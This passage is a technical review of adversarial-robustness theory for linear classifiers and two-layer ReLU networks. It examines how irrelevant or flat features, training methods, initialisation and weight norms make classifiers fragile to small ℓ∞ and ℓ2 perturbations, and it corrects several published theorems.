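This classifier's fragility seems to contradict an earlier result, Theorem 1 of Suggala and colleagues. Under that theorem, if every possible classifier is allowed, any classifier that minimises clean error plus λ times label-preserving risk is an optimal rule for any λ ≥ 0.

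The proof uses the fact that all optimal rules in the Gaussian mixture give the same answers except on a set of probability zero. A classifier that disagrees with the optimal rule on a set of inputs with positive probability therefore has strictly higher clean error. Its label-preserving risk can't be lower, because the optimal rule's is zero, so the classifier doesn't minimise the sum of the two. Suggala and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is unnecessary when there is only one optimal rule, provided that ordinary training finds the exact minimum over all classifiers.

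They also prove a version for the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors. This version requires the probability of class +1 to stay at least a fixed distance from one half, which they call a mild condition. The Gaussian mixture violates it because this probability passes smoothly through one half at the boundary.

Theorem 1 also depends on the choice of risk. If we replace label-preserving risk with the increase from clean to robust error, the optimal rule no longer has zero risk. Its increase in the running example is about 1.5 points at a budget of 0.097. A classifier that always outputs +1 has no increase but a clean error of 50%, and for any λ above about 32 its total is lower than the optimal rule's. Suggala and colleagues prove in general that, when some inputs always lie within the budget of the boundary, a large enough λ makes the minimiser differ from every optimal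 rule.

Theorem 1 applies only to classifiers that exactly minimise clean error, so it does not cover the constructed classifier. That classifier's clean error is only 0.9 percentage points above the minimum, yet its adversarial risk is at least 95%.

The classifier and the optimal rule disagree on only 1.6% of ordinary inputs, and clean error depends on the probability of the region where they disagree. Label-preserving risk depends instead on how many inputs can be moved into that region by an allowed perturbation. Almost every input can be, if we measure the perturbation by the largest change in any coordinate. For the optimal rule itself the region is empty, so its label-preserving risk is zero.

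Ordinary test data would hardly ever reveal this weakness. Let a be the vector of irrelevant weights, which has length 1. On ordinary inputs, aᵀx follows a standard normal distribution, so it almost always lies between −4 and 4. The attack shifts it by 9.7. No single coordinate looks unusual, but the combination almost never occurs by chance, so clean error does not measure how the classifier behaves on such inputs. Somebody who knew the weights could easily detect the attack by computing aᵀx.

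Requiring a lower clean error doesn't solve the problem. If we shrink all the irrelevant weights to a tenth of their size, the error formulas give a clean error within 0.01 percentage points of the optimum. With 10,000 irrelevant features, the attack then needs ten times the budget, 0.97. But with a million, a budget of 0.097 is again enough to flip about 97% of inputs. Enough irrelevant features make the same attack possible for any excess error above zero, so a limit on excess clean error alone can't guarantee a low label-preserving risk in every dimension. In Suggala and colleagues' terms, the two risks are not calibrated.

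*Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows that being nearly optimal under attack can limit a classifier's irrelevant weights, for a Gaussian mixture with ℓ2 attacks. The paper uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the margin of a right answer grows. If some classifier without irrelevant weights has a loss below one half, then for every classifier close enough to the minimum loss, the sum of its squared irrelevant weights is at most a constant times its excess loss. The constant doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant features. The result also covers irrelevant features that never vary, where clean error doesn't restrict the weights.

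This guarantee limits only the ℓ2 norm of the irrelevant weights, so their ℓ1 norm can still be √(d−k) times as large. In the earlier example with 1% of the squared weight on irrelevant features, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.166 was enough to raise the robust error to 50%. Being nearly optimal against ℓ2 attacks therefore doesn't protect a classifier against ℓ∞ attacks.

### A classifier that uses half of the informative features

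A classifier can also be fragile because it omits useful features. In Theorem 5 of Suggala and colleagues, all d features are informative and each has mean √(2/d), so ‖μ‖₂² = 2. The most accurate classifier restricted to the first half of the features weights them equally and misclassifies Φ(−1) ≈ 15.9% of inputs, while the optimal rule misclassifies Φ(−√2) ≈ 7.9%.

An attacker lowers every feature in the first half by ε and raises every feature in the second half by ε. The two changes cancel in the optimal rule's score. (The printed proof specifies only the lowering, which would change that score on its own.) The restricted classifier uses only the first half, so with weights of length 1 its score falls by ε√(d/2). A budget of order 1/√d is therefore enough to flip a large share of inputs. Suggala and colleagues state that for a large enough constant C, a budget of C/√d gives a label-preserving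 risk above 95%.

That number can't be right for the signal they chose. For class +1, the restricted classifier's score is 1 + A and the optimal rule's score is proportional to 2 + A + B, where A and B are independent standard normal variables. The signs of these scores differ on about 13% of inputs. On 10.7% only the restricted classifier is wrong, and on 2.7% only the optimal rule is wrong. Since inputs on which the two rules disagree beforehand never count, the risk can't exceed about 87%, however large the budget. (This is a new calculation from the paper's constants, and the paper does not contain it.)

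The proof goes wrong when it takes the probability of a flip to be at least 95% among inputs that the optimal rule gets right. That probability can't exceed 88%, because the restricted classifier already gets 12% of those inputs wrong.

The theorem becomes true with a stronger signal. If every mean is twice as large, the two rules have clean errors of 2.3% and 0.2%, so they agree on at least 97.5% of inputs. A budget of about 7/√d is then enough for a risk above 95%. The original qualitative claim, that the most accurate classifier in a restricted class can have a high label-preserving risk, is correct even with the weaker signal.

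By the ordinary measure, however, the restricted classifier is not especially fragile. Its robust error and the optimal rule's both reach 50% when the perturbation budget ε equals √(2/d), the mean of each feature, and above that budget the optimal rule has the higher robust error. The restricted classifier's specific weakness appears only when we consider just the perturbations that leave the optimal rule's answer unchanged. In the sparse mixture of Theorem 6, both measures show the weakness.

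### How much accuracy robustness costs

A set of classifiers that are too simple may not include a robust one. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task in which each feature independently equals the label y with probability 51% and −y with probability 49%. A majority vote over 10,000 such features misclassifies about 2.3% of inputs. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can change the sum of the features by 5,000, while the sum's average size is 200.

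Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier is vulnerable on this task. At a budget of 0.5, a linear classifier's robust error is at least about 11% however many features there are, even though its clean error can be arbitrarily close to zero. A slightly richer classifier avoids the problem by rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before taking the vote. The rounding undoes the attack completely, so this classifier's robust error equals its clean error.

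Nakkiran also derived an explicit trade-off for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. Their robust error is at least 1 − (clean error)^γ for some fixed power γ, so a very low clean error forces a robust error close to 100%. Nakkiran suggests that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in practice may likewise come from the classifiers people use rather than from the tasks.

This explanation doesn't fit the sparse mixture, where the optimal rule is linear and robust. The constructed classifier is fragile because of its particular weights. Rounding wouldn't work for this mixture either, since Gaussian features can take any real value.

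Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, examined the opposite extreme, in which any classifier is allowed. They took the classifier with the lowest robust error for a budget ε and asked how far its boundary can be from the optimal rule's. They measure geometric accuracy by the largest distance, within a fixed bounded region, from a point that one rule assigns to a class to the other rule's region for the same class.

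They proved that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the optimal boundary may have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth in a sense that depends on the attacker's norm. The result holds for any norm, but it requires the difference between the two class densities to grow steadily with distance from the boundary. The Gaussian mixture satisfies this within any bounded region, and its flat boundary is smooth enough for the stronger bound. The idea of the proof is that if the robust classifier's region extended too far beyond the optimal one, cutting a ball out of it would lower the robust error, which is impossible because the robust classifier already minimises that error.

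In the running example, robustness requires no loss of accuracy at all. Among linear classifiers, the optimal rule also has the lowest robust error at a budget of 0.097, because its weights are equal on the relevant features and zero elsewhere.

The bound of Morris and colleagues is much less informative in high dimensions. In the smooth case, its constant grows in proportion to d even if the relevant properties of the densities stay fixed. The budget in Theorem 6 shrinks only as 1/√d, so their product grows as √d. Their finite-data version needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where ε is the budget and C is between 1.5 and 3. With a budget of 0.1 and 10,010 features, that is more than 10^15,000 examples even if C is 1.5.

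These results don't conflict with Theorem 6, because they start from a different assumption. Morris and colleagues assume the lowest possible robust error and deduce that the boundary is close to the optimal one, whereas Suggala and colleagues assume a nearly optimal clean error and show that the classifier can still be fragile. A low robust error implies a low clean error, since an attacker can leave the input unchanged, but a low clean error doesn't imply a low robust error.

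### An existence proof

Suggala and colleagues chose the irrelevant weights by hand. The running example has 2^10,000 possible sign patterns for these weights, all with the same clean error and fragility. Nothing in the data favours any of these patterns over weights of zero, and someone who knew the distribution and minimised clean error exactly would set every irrelevant weight to zero.

Theorem 6 therefore proves that a classifier with 2% clean error can be extremely fragile, but not that training would ever produce one. The theorem doesn't specify a training method or a number of examples, and both affect whether training leaves this much weight on useless features.

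## When training on noisy data produces fragile weights

Ordinary training can produce weights very similar to those of the constructed classifier. In any finite sample, each irrelevant feature correlates slightly with the labels by chance. A learning method that fits these correlations puts a small weight on every irrelevant feature.

### Averaging the training examples

The plug-in classifier multiplies each training input x by its label y and averages the products to get its weights. Since x is yμ plus noise, each product is μ plus noise. With σ = 1, the average of n products is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/√n in every coordinate.

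The relevant weights are therefore close to their correct values, but the irrelevant weights are only noise, and their squares sum to about (d−k)/n. The absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian variable averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the absolute values of the irrelevant weights sum to about 0.80(d−k)/√n.

If there are as many training examples as irrelevant features, the plug-in classifier's irrelevant weights have an ℓ2 norm of about 1 and an ℓ1 norm of about √(2/π)·√d. In the running example, these norms are about 1 and 80, compared with 1 and 100 for the constructed classifier. The plug-in classifier has a smaller ℓ1 norm because its irrelevant weights differ in size, and weights of equal size have the largest possible ℓ1 norm for a given ℓ2 norm.

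Putting these norms into the error formulas gives

clean error ≈ Φ(−‖μ‖₂² / √(‖μ‖₂² + (d−k)/n)),

and the attacker lowers the average score by about ε(‖μ‖₁ + 0.80(d−k)/√n). The table applies this to the running example.

| Training examples | ℓ2 norm of irrelevant weights | ℓ1 norm of irrelevant weights | Clean error | Robust error at ℓ∞ budget 0.097 | ℓ∞ budget for 50% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
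| 1,000 | 3.2 | 252 | 10.5% | nearly 100% | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 80 | 2.3% | 93% | 0.056 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 25 | 1.5% | 22% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 8 | 1.4% | 6% | 0.32 |
| Optimal rule | 0 | 0 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.695 |

These percentages come from approximate calculations, not simulations. The calculations use typical values for the norms of the random weights. With this many features, the norms vary little between samples, so the percentages should usually be right to within one percentage point.

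With 10,000 examples, the plug-in classifier has the same clean error as the constructed classifier and is almost as fragile. Most of this fragility comes from the irrelevant features. An attacker who changes only those features, which leaves μᵀx unchanged, can flip about 88% of the classifier's answers.

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the clean error by less than one percentage point but the robust error by about 70 points. Someone who measured only the clean error would have little reason to collect the extra data.

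Training error is even more misleading. Each training example adds its own noise to the weights, which raises the classifier's score on that example by about d/n. With 1,000 examples, this increase is about 10, twice the average score on new inputs, so the classifier gets almost every training example right but misclassifies 10.5% of new ones.

### How much more data robustness takes

Clean error is low only when the noise from the irrelevant weights is small compared with the signal, which requires n to grow in proportion to d. Robust error at a fixed ℓ∞ budget ε is low only when 0.80ε(d−k)/√n is small compared with ‖μ‖₂², which requires n to grow in proportion to d².

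In the running example, the robust error at a budget of 0.097 falls to 50% with about 34,000 examples. With 100,000 irrelevant features instead of 10,000, reaching 50% takes about 3.4 million examples, although 100,000 examples are still enough for a clean error of 2.3%.

If the budget shrinks as 1/√d, the required n grows only in proportion to d. But collecting examples at the same rate as features never makes the classifier safe. With a million irrelevant features, a million examples and a budget of 0.0097, the robust error is about 89%.

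Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can need more data whatever the learning method. In their Gaussian mixture, μ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has a mean of about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4).

- One training example is enough for the plug-in classifier to reach a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability.
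- The plug-in classifier also reaches a robust error of at most 1% if it has at least a constant times ε²√d examples. This holds for ℓ∞ budgets from d^(−1/4)/4 to 1/4. For smaller budgets, one example is enough.
- If the coordinates of μ are independent standard normal variables and the noise is a suitable constant times d^(1/4), no learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, its expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

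The last figure is almost 50%, the robust error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. For a fixed ε, training a robust classifier therefore takes about √d times as much data as training an accurate one, up to a logarithmic factor.

The argument used for the running example gives the same rate. If we ignore constants and rescale the inputs so that σ = 1, the average score is √d, the ℓ1 norm of the noise in the weights is d/√n, and the budget is ε/d^(1/4). The attack is weaker than the signal when εd^(3/4)/√n is less than √d, or equivalently when n exceeds ε²√d.

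The lower bound also holds for a weaker attacker who doesn't know the classifier or see the input, because the proof uses a single perturbation for each class.

However, the bound depends on the distribution of the data. Schmidt and colleagues also considered features that can only be +1 or −1. Linear learners again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's task, needs only one training example to be robust to any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1.

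They found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A network trained on attacked images fitted its training set even under attack, but on new images it was right 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one.

The lower bound is for a Gaussian mixture with a dense mean, where practically every feature is relevant. It reflects how hard it is for a learner to estimate a separate mean for each of the d features. The bound doesn't apply to the sparse mixture, where a learner mainly has to find out which features to ignore.

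That can take much less data. In the running example, with 1,000 training points, the relevant weights are about 0.695 in absolute value, while the largest of the 10,000 irrelevant weights is about 0.13. Thresholding, which sets small weights to zero, could easily separate them. The plug-in classifier is fragile because it keeps every weight, even though the sample contains enough information to discard the irrelevant ones.

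### Fitting every training example

Logistic regression trained by gradient descent is more common than simple averaging. It adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the logistic loss. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, this method gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

In high dimensions, this classifier can be close to the plug-in classifier. If the training inputs all have the same length and are exactly at right angles to each other, the shortest weight vector that gives each of them a margin of at least 1 is the sum of y·x over the training inputs, divided by the squared length of an input. This is a multiple of the plug-in weights. Real samples meet these conditions only approximately, but independent Gaussian inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

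In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied maximum-margin classifiers when the true rule is as sparse as possible. Their inputs come from one round Gaussian cloud, and the label is always the sign of the first feature, so no label is wrong. The main experiment used 1,000 training examples with 8,000 features, all but one irrelevant.

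The study used adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each training example, here within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. It also added a ridge penalty, λ times the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights. As λ goes to zero, the trained classifier approaches the one with the largest margin on the perturbed training examples.

Once the classifier got every attacked training example right, reducing the penalty λ further substantially increased both its clean error and its robust error on new inputs, even though there were no wrong labels to fit. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect, so stopping early helped.

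The attacks used in training could themselves have introduced label noise. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 can push an input across the true boundary if its first feature lies between −0.1 and 0.1, as it does for about 8% of inputs. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with consistent perturbations, which can't change the first feature. The robust errors were similar, and the classifier that fitted every training example was still worse than one with a well-chosen penalty.

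They also derived exact limits for both errors as n and d grow at a fixed ratio and the ℓ∞ budget shrinks as 1/√d. The limits show the same benefit from the penalty, and simulations with 1,000 examples agreed with them.

The labels are always correct, but the irrelevant features are still random. Stopping before the margin is as large as possible helps because the true rule has a very small minimum margin on the training data, even though its average margin is large. Some examples always fall close to the boundary. With 1,000 examples, the distance from the true boundary averages about 0.8, while the smallest distance is typically about 0.001.

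A classifier can increase its smallest margin by putting weight on the noise in the examples near the boundary. Because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, noise from one example does little to increase the margins of the others. To secure a margin on every example, the classifier has to include some noise from many of them, which spreads its weight over thousands of irrelevant features.

A strong ridge penalty keeps the weights small. For small weights, the loss is nearly linear, so minimising it mainly increases the average margin minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the irrelevant weights. Fitting the noise of one difficult example barely improves an average over 1,000 examples, so the trained weights are sparser.

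Donhauser and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. Their simulations support it because the robust error closely follows the ratio of the weights' ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm as λ changes.

They proved a version of the argument for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The error in the weights has one part parallel to the true weights and one perpendicular to them. The ordinary squared error counts both parts equally, but a consistent ℓ2 attack makes the perpendicular part count more. With more features than examples, a larger ridge penalty reduces the perpendicular part faster than it increases the parallel part. The best penalty is then zero for ordinary error but positive under a sufficiently strong attack.

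In one experiment, Donhauser and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training examples. Surprisingly, a moderate number of wrong labels reduced the robust error when there was no ridge penalty. The wrong labels made it impossible to fit every attacked example, so training could no longer reach the maximum-margin classifier. The researchers don't recommend mislabelling as a defence, because a well-chosen penalty always worked better.

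### When the ℓ2 norm shrinks but the ℓ1 norm does not

The ridge penalty is only an indirect remedy, since it limits the ℓ2 norm of the weights, while the damage from an ℓ∞ attack depends on their ℓ1 norm. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, showed how differently these two norms can behave in linear regression. An attack with budget ε raises the absolute prediction error from |e| to |e| + ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the ℓ1 norm if the attack is ℓ∞. The mean squared error under attack is therefore at least the sum of the ordinary mean squared error and ε²‖w‖\*², and at most twice that sum.

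The minimum-norm solution fits every training example exactly with the smallest possible ℓ2 norm. If the true weights have ℓ2 norm r and the observations contain no noise, the weights learned from n examples with d features have an ℓ2 norm of about r√(n/d). This shrinks as the number of features grows, while the ℓ1 norm stays near 0.8r√n. With 100 examples and r = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 features reduces the ℓ2 norm from about 0.32 to 0.03, but the ℓ1 norm remains near 8.

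Ribeiro and Schön proved that the ℓ2 norm shrinks, but the ℓ1 result is a conjecture, and they estimated its constant, 0.8, from simulations. The constant is probably √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 again, because the minimum-norm solution spreads its weight over the features much like Gaussian noise. The conjecture can't be exact for every weight vector, since the solution recovers sparse true weights without spreading them when n equals d. But it is plausible when there are many more features than examples.

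They also simulated data in which 20 hidden variables determine the outcome and each feature is a noisy mixture of them. As they added features, the ordinary error and the error under ℓ2 attacks fell, while the error under ℓ∞ attacks rose without limit.

Part of this rise comes from how they scaled the inputs. They divided each feature by √d to keep the length of the whole input constant, but left the ℓ∞ budget at 0.1. This is equivalent to keeping the original features and multiplying the budget by √d. With 10,000 features, the budget would be ten times the noise in each feature. When they divided by √(log d) instead, which keeps the largest coordinate roughly constant, the ℓ∞ error hardly changed.

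Ribeiro and Schön point out that well-known examples of adversarial fragility, including one by Goodfellow and colleagues, contain the same mismatch. The running example does not have this mismatch because its budget shrinks as the number of irrelevant features grows.

The ℓ2 result doesn't carry over to classification either. A regression becomes less sensitive when all its weights shrink, because its predictions shrink too. For a linear classifier, only the ratio of the weights' ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm matters, and shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change it. In Ribeiro and Schön's regression, this ratio grows as √d, as it does for the plug-in classifier.

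A penalty also has to act on the right norm. In experiments, the ℓ1 norm of the weights kept growing with the number of features under a ridge penalty, however strong, but not under an ℓ1 penalty or adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks.

### When an attack that preserves the true score exists

Vilucchio and colleagues worked out exactly when a consistent attack, one with μᵀδ = 0, can flip a linear classifier's answer.

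For such an attack, adding any multiple of μ to the weights makes no difference, because (w − νμ)ᵀδ = wᵀδ for every number ν. The attacker therefore can't gain more than ε‖w − νμ‖\*, whichever ν we choose. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that the best attack reaches the smallest of these limits. A consistent attack that flips the classifier's answer on x exists exactly when

ε·D ≥ |wᵀx|, where D is the smallest value of ‖w − νμ‖\* over all ν.

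D is the distance from the classifier's weights to the nearest multiple of the true weights, measured in the dual norm. D is zero for any multiple of the optimal rule, so no consistent attack exists against such a classifier. The condition doesn't depend on the data distribution, so it also applies to the mixture.

For the constructed classifier and an ℓ∞ attack, the best choice is ν = 1, which cancels all the relevant weights. This leaves d−k weights of size 1/√(d−k), whose absolute values sum to D = √(d−k), which is 100 in the running example. A budget of 0.097 then shifts the score by 9.66, as in the proof of Theorem 6. By this condition, a consistent attack can flip the classifier's answer on 97.7% of inputs, including the ones it originally got wrong.

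In the mixture, a consistent attacker with budget ε causes exactly the same error as an unrestricted attacker whose budget is smaller by the factor D/‖w‖\*. The next table shows how much the restriction weakens attacks on the constructed classifier.

| Norm of the budget | ‖w‖\* | D | Budget for 50% error, any attack | Budget for 50% error, consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 106.95 | 100 | 0.045 | 0.048 |
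| ℓ2 | 2.41 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| ℓ1 | 0.695 | 0.01 | 6.95 | 483 |

Restricting attackers to irrelevant features hardly affects an ℓ∞ attacker, who gets nearly all the gain from those features. An ℓ2 attacker needs more than twice the budget required without the restriction. An ℓ1 attacker needs about 70 times its unrestricted budget, because the best unrestricted ℓ1 attack changes a single relevant feature.

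### Trained classifiers when n and d grow together

Vilucchio and colleagues then apply this condition to trained classifiers. They let n and d grow at a fixed ratio and assume that a linear rule determines the labels without error. They fit the classifiers by minimising a convex loss plus a ridge penalty, with or without adversarial training.

They give each feature a variance of 1/d instead of 1, so we multiply their budgets by √d to compare them with the running example. Their ℓ∞ budgets shrink as 1/d and their ℓ2 budgets as 1/√d. After rescaling to σ = 1, the ℓ∞ budget shrinks as 1/√d, as in Theorem 6, and the ℓ2 budget stays constant. They chose these rates because budgets that shrink more slowly would eventually flip every answer, and budgets that shrink faster would eventually have no effect.

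Under these assumptions, the random errors of a trained classifier converge to fixed values. Suppose σ = 1 and the attack budgets are c in the ℓ2 norm and c/√d in the ℓ∞ norm. After ordinary or ℓ2 adversarial training, a consistent ℓ2 attack gains c times the length of the component of w orthogonal to the true weights, and a consistent ℓ∞ attack gains √(2/π) times as much. For unrestricted attacks, the full length of w replaces the length of this component.

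The factor √(2/π) appears here for the same reason as in the plug-in classifier. Training leaves errors that are spread over the coordinates like Gaussian noise, even if the true rule uses only a few of them. A round Gaussian cloud and a ridge penalty are both the same in every direction, so a method that combines them does not favor weight vectors with many zeros.

The formulas agreed well with simulations that used 500 features and ten runs per setting. With 500 training examples, ordinary training and very little ridge penalty, a consistent ℓ2 attack needed a length of only about 1 (with σ = 1) to flip half the answers, while a typical input has a length of about 22. By the formulas, an ℓ∞ attack would need to change each feature by about 0.056 to do the same.

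All the errors fell as the number of examples per feature increased. The error under consistent attacks fell faster than the ordinary robust error. This is because more data aligns the weights with the true rule, but an unrestricted attacker can still move inputs along the signal.

Vilucchio and colleagues also found that ℓ2 attacks caused more errors than ℓ∞ attacks. Every perturbation within their ℓ∞ budget also fits within the matching ℓ2 budget, so this result doesn't mean that ℓ∞ fragility is the smaller problem.

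They call consistent attacks irreducible under their assumptions. If the true weights can take any value in a continuous range, even the best learning method makes some error in their direction when the number of examples per feature, n/d, is fixed. But they note that sparse true weights can be an exception, because a method that exploits the sparsity may recover them exactly once n/d is large enough. They also say sparse classifiers can behave differently from dense ones. In a sparse mixture, a trained classifier's fragility may therefore come from the learning method.

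### When extra features help

Adding features can also make a classifier more robust. Vilucchio and colleagues show this in a model where d hidden variables determine the label and the learner observes p features. If p is larger than d, each of the first d features is a hidden variable plus noise, and the remaining p−d features are pure noise.

As in the sparse mixture, these extra features carry no information about the label. But the attacker in this model changes the hidden variables, and the extra features don't depend on them. Any weight on the extra features therefore adds ordinary noise to the score but gives the attacker nothing to exploit. The model also keeps the total noise fixed, so each informative feature becomes less noisy as p grows.

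Vilucchio and colleagues measure two types of error under consistent attacks. The consistent boundary error counts inputs the classifier got right before the attack and gets wrong after it. The consistent robust error also counts inputs the classifier got wrong before the attack, so it equals the clean error plus the consistent boundary error.

After adversarial training with the best settings, more data reduced all the errors. Adding features, which raised p/n, reduced the consistent robust error over the range examined, but the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed about the same or rose slightly. The classifier was more accurate overall, but an attacker could undo slightly more of its correct answers.

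A small neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the same pattern. When Vilucchio and colleagues kept 1,000 hidden variables and increased the number of features from 1,000 to 16,000, the consistent robust error fell because the network became more accurate on unperturbed inputs. They also built such a model from images of handwritten digits and images of shoes. The boundary error again rose with the number of features, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data.

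In the calculation, both trends reverse when p is extremely large compared with n, with the consistent robust error rising and the boundary error falling. This implies that the clean error rises too, so fewer correct answers remain for an attacker to turn into errors. The reversal did not appear in the neural-network experiment, so the evidence for it comes from the calculation.

These results show that the danger of irrelevant features depends on which features an attacker can change. The attacker can change every feature in the sparse mixture, so the results are no reason to consider irrelevant features harmless.

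Limiting the attacker to a few underlying variables doesn't always make a classifier safe, though. In *Classification and Adversarial Examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai studied classifiers that compute many features, such as sine waves of different frequencies, from a low-dimensional input. The attacker could change only the input, not individual features, but even a small change to the input can affect every feature at once. The minimum-norm solution was still vulnerable, because its predictions were much more sensitive near the training points than elsewhere.

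Narang and colleagues found the same behaviour theoretically for random features and experimentally for polynomial features. Their classifier is linear in the computed features but not in the input, so its sensitivity can vary between inputs, whereas a linear classifier in the sparse mixture is equally sensitive at every input.

The sparse mixture also differs from most real data in that its noise is equally strong in every direction. Vilucchio and colleagues examined ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian data whose variance falls steadily from one direction to the next. They compared classifiers that were equally well aligned with the true rule and had the same amount of misplaced weight. Classifiers with the misplaced weight on low-variance directions were more vulnerable than those with it on high-variance directions. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries show the same effect. If the data do not vary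 at all in a direction, the training examples contain no information about the weight there.

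## When the data do not vary in most directions

A pixel that is black in every image is as useless for classification as a pixel full of noise, but it affects training differently. A weight on a noisy pixel adds noise to the score, so the clean error is lowest when that weight is zero, and a learner with enough data can learn to set it to zero. A weight on a pixel that is always zero has no effect on any ordinary input, so every value of that weight gives the same clean error, and no amount of data can show which is best.

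Such a pixel is an example of a flat direction, one in which the data do not vary. A flat direction can also involve several features. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, the difference between them is zero in every image. Raising one pixel's weight and lowering the other's by the same amount then does not change any image's score unless an attacker makes the two pixels differ.

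### Gradient descent leaves some weights untouched

Suggala and colleagues studied a version of the sparse mixture in which the k relevant features are as before, but the d−k irrelevant features are zero in every input. Any weight vector that equals μ on the relevant features is then optimal, whatever its other weights are. These weight vectors all give the same answers on ordinary inputs, but their answers can differ once an attacker moves the irrelevant features away from zero.

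Their Theorem 7 is that gradient descent with random initial weights ends at a fragile optimal rule. The proof has four steps.

1. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss on one example is a multiple of the input x. Each training step therefore changes the weights by a combination of training inputs.
2. Every training input is zero in the flat features, so the weights on these features keep their random initial values.
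3. The relevant weights converge to μ, so the clean error approaches its minimum.
4. An attacker moves the flat features as in the attack on the constructed classifier, which changes the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the leftover weights.

As in Theorem 6, a strong enough signal and an ℓ∞ budget of 2‖μ‖₂²/√(d−k) give a label-preserving risk of at least 95%.

The theorem as stated needs two corrections. It gives the trained classifier's error as zero, but the classes overlap in the relevant features, so only the excess over the optimal error can be zero. With the running example's signal, the clean error is 1.4%. The theorem also sets the variance of the initial weights to 1/√(d−k), but the norms in the proof require the standard deviation to be about 1/√(d−k). With 10,000 flat features, the stated variance gives a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the required 0.01.

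The table shows how much this matters in the running example if the irrelevant features are flat and the relevant weights equal μ. The percentages are calculated from the error formulas for an attacker who changes only the flat features.

| Standard deviation of initial weights | ℓ2 norm of flat weights | ℓ1 norm of flat weights | Clean error | Answers flipped at ℓ∞ budget 0.097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
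| 0.1 (as printed) | 10 | 798 | 1.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 (as the proof needs) | 1 | 80 | 1.4% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.4% | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4% | 0% |

The printed variance makes the classifier even more fragile than the proof requires. With the smaller variance, the figure is 90% instead of 95% because the ℓ1 norm of Gaussian weights is about 0.80√(d−k), not √(d−k). A budget of 0.106 brings the figure back to 95%.

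Step 3 also depends on the loss. The class probabilities in the mixture are a logistic function of 2μᵀx, so logistic regression converges to relevant weights of 2μ, not μ. This doubles the ordinary score but leaves the leftover weights unchanged, so the 90% figure falls to about 33%. Doubling the budget brings it back to 90%. The budget an attacker needs still shrinks as 1/√(d−k), which is the important part of the theorem.

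### Zero initialisation and weight decay

Suggala and colleagues take Theorem 7 as evidence that ordinary training is inherently insufficient and adversarial training is needed. For linear classifiers, much simpler changes are enough. If all the weights start at zero, step 2 of the proof implies that the flat weights stay at zero, so the attack in step 4 gains nothing. Starting at zero doesn't make the final classifier less accurate, because the loss is convex and gradient descent reaches its minimum from any starting point.

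Weight decay, the usual way of applying a ridge penalty, has a similar effect. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies a flat weight by 1 − ηλ. Fitting the data counteracts this decay for the relevant weights but not for the flat ones. If ηλ is 0.001, the flat weights shrink to a tenth of their initial size in about 2,300 steps, which takes the classifier from the second row of the table to the third.

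The plug-in classifier also avoids this problem. It averages inputs that are zero in the flat features, so its weights on those features are exactly zero. Its fragility came from noise. More data reduce the weights that come from noise, and starting at zero removes the weights left over from initialisation, but neither remedy fixes the other problem.

### Leftover weights in a neural network

A neural network can't start with all its weights at zero, because its neurons would have no gradient to learn from. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative (ReLU). The network outputs a weighted sum of these values, and the sign of that sum gives the predicted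 class.

Their data lie in a linear subspace and do not vary in the g directions orthogonal to it. They train only the first layer, starting from Gaussian weights with variance 1/d, a standard choice that matches the corrected version of Theorem 7. As in the linear case, training changes each neuron's weights only within the data subspace.

Melamed and colleagues first prove that the output is sensitive to movement in the flat directions. If a fraction a of the m neurons is active on an input (their weighted sums are not negative), the gradient in the flat directions has length at least √(a·g/(2d)) with high probability. When half the neurons are active and half the directions are flat, this bound is about 0.35 for any d.

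A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will flip the answer, so they also construct one. It adds up the leftover weights of the neurons that vote for one class and subtracts those of the neurons that vote for the other. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the required length varies. That length is at most

8√2 · |output| · √(d/g) / a′,

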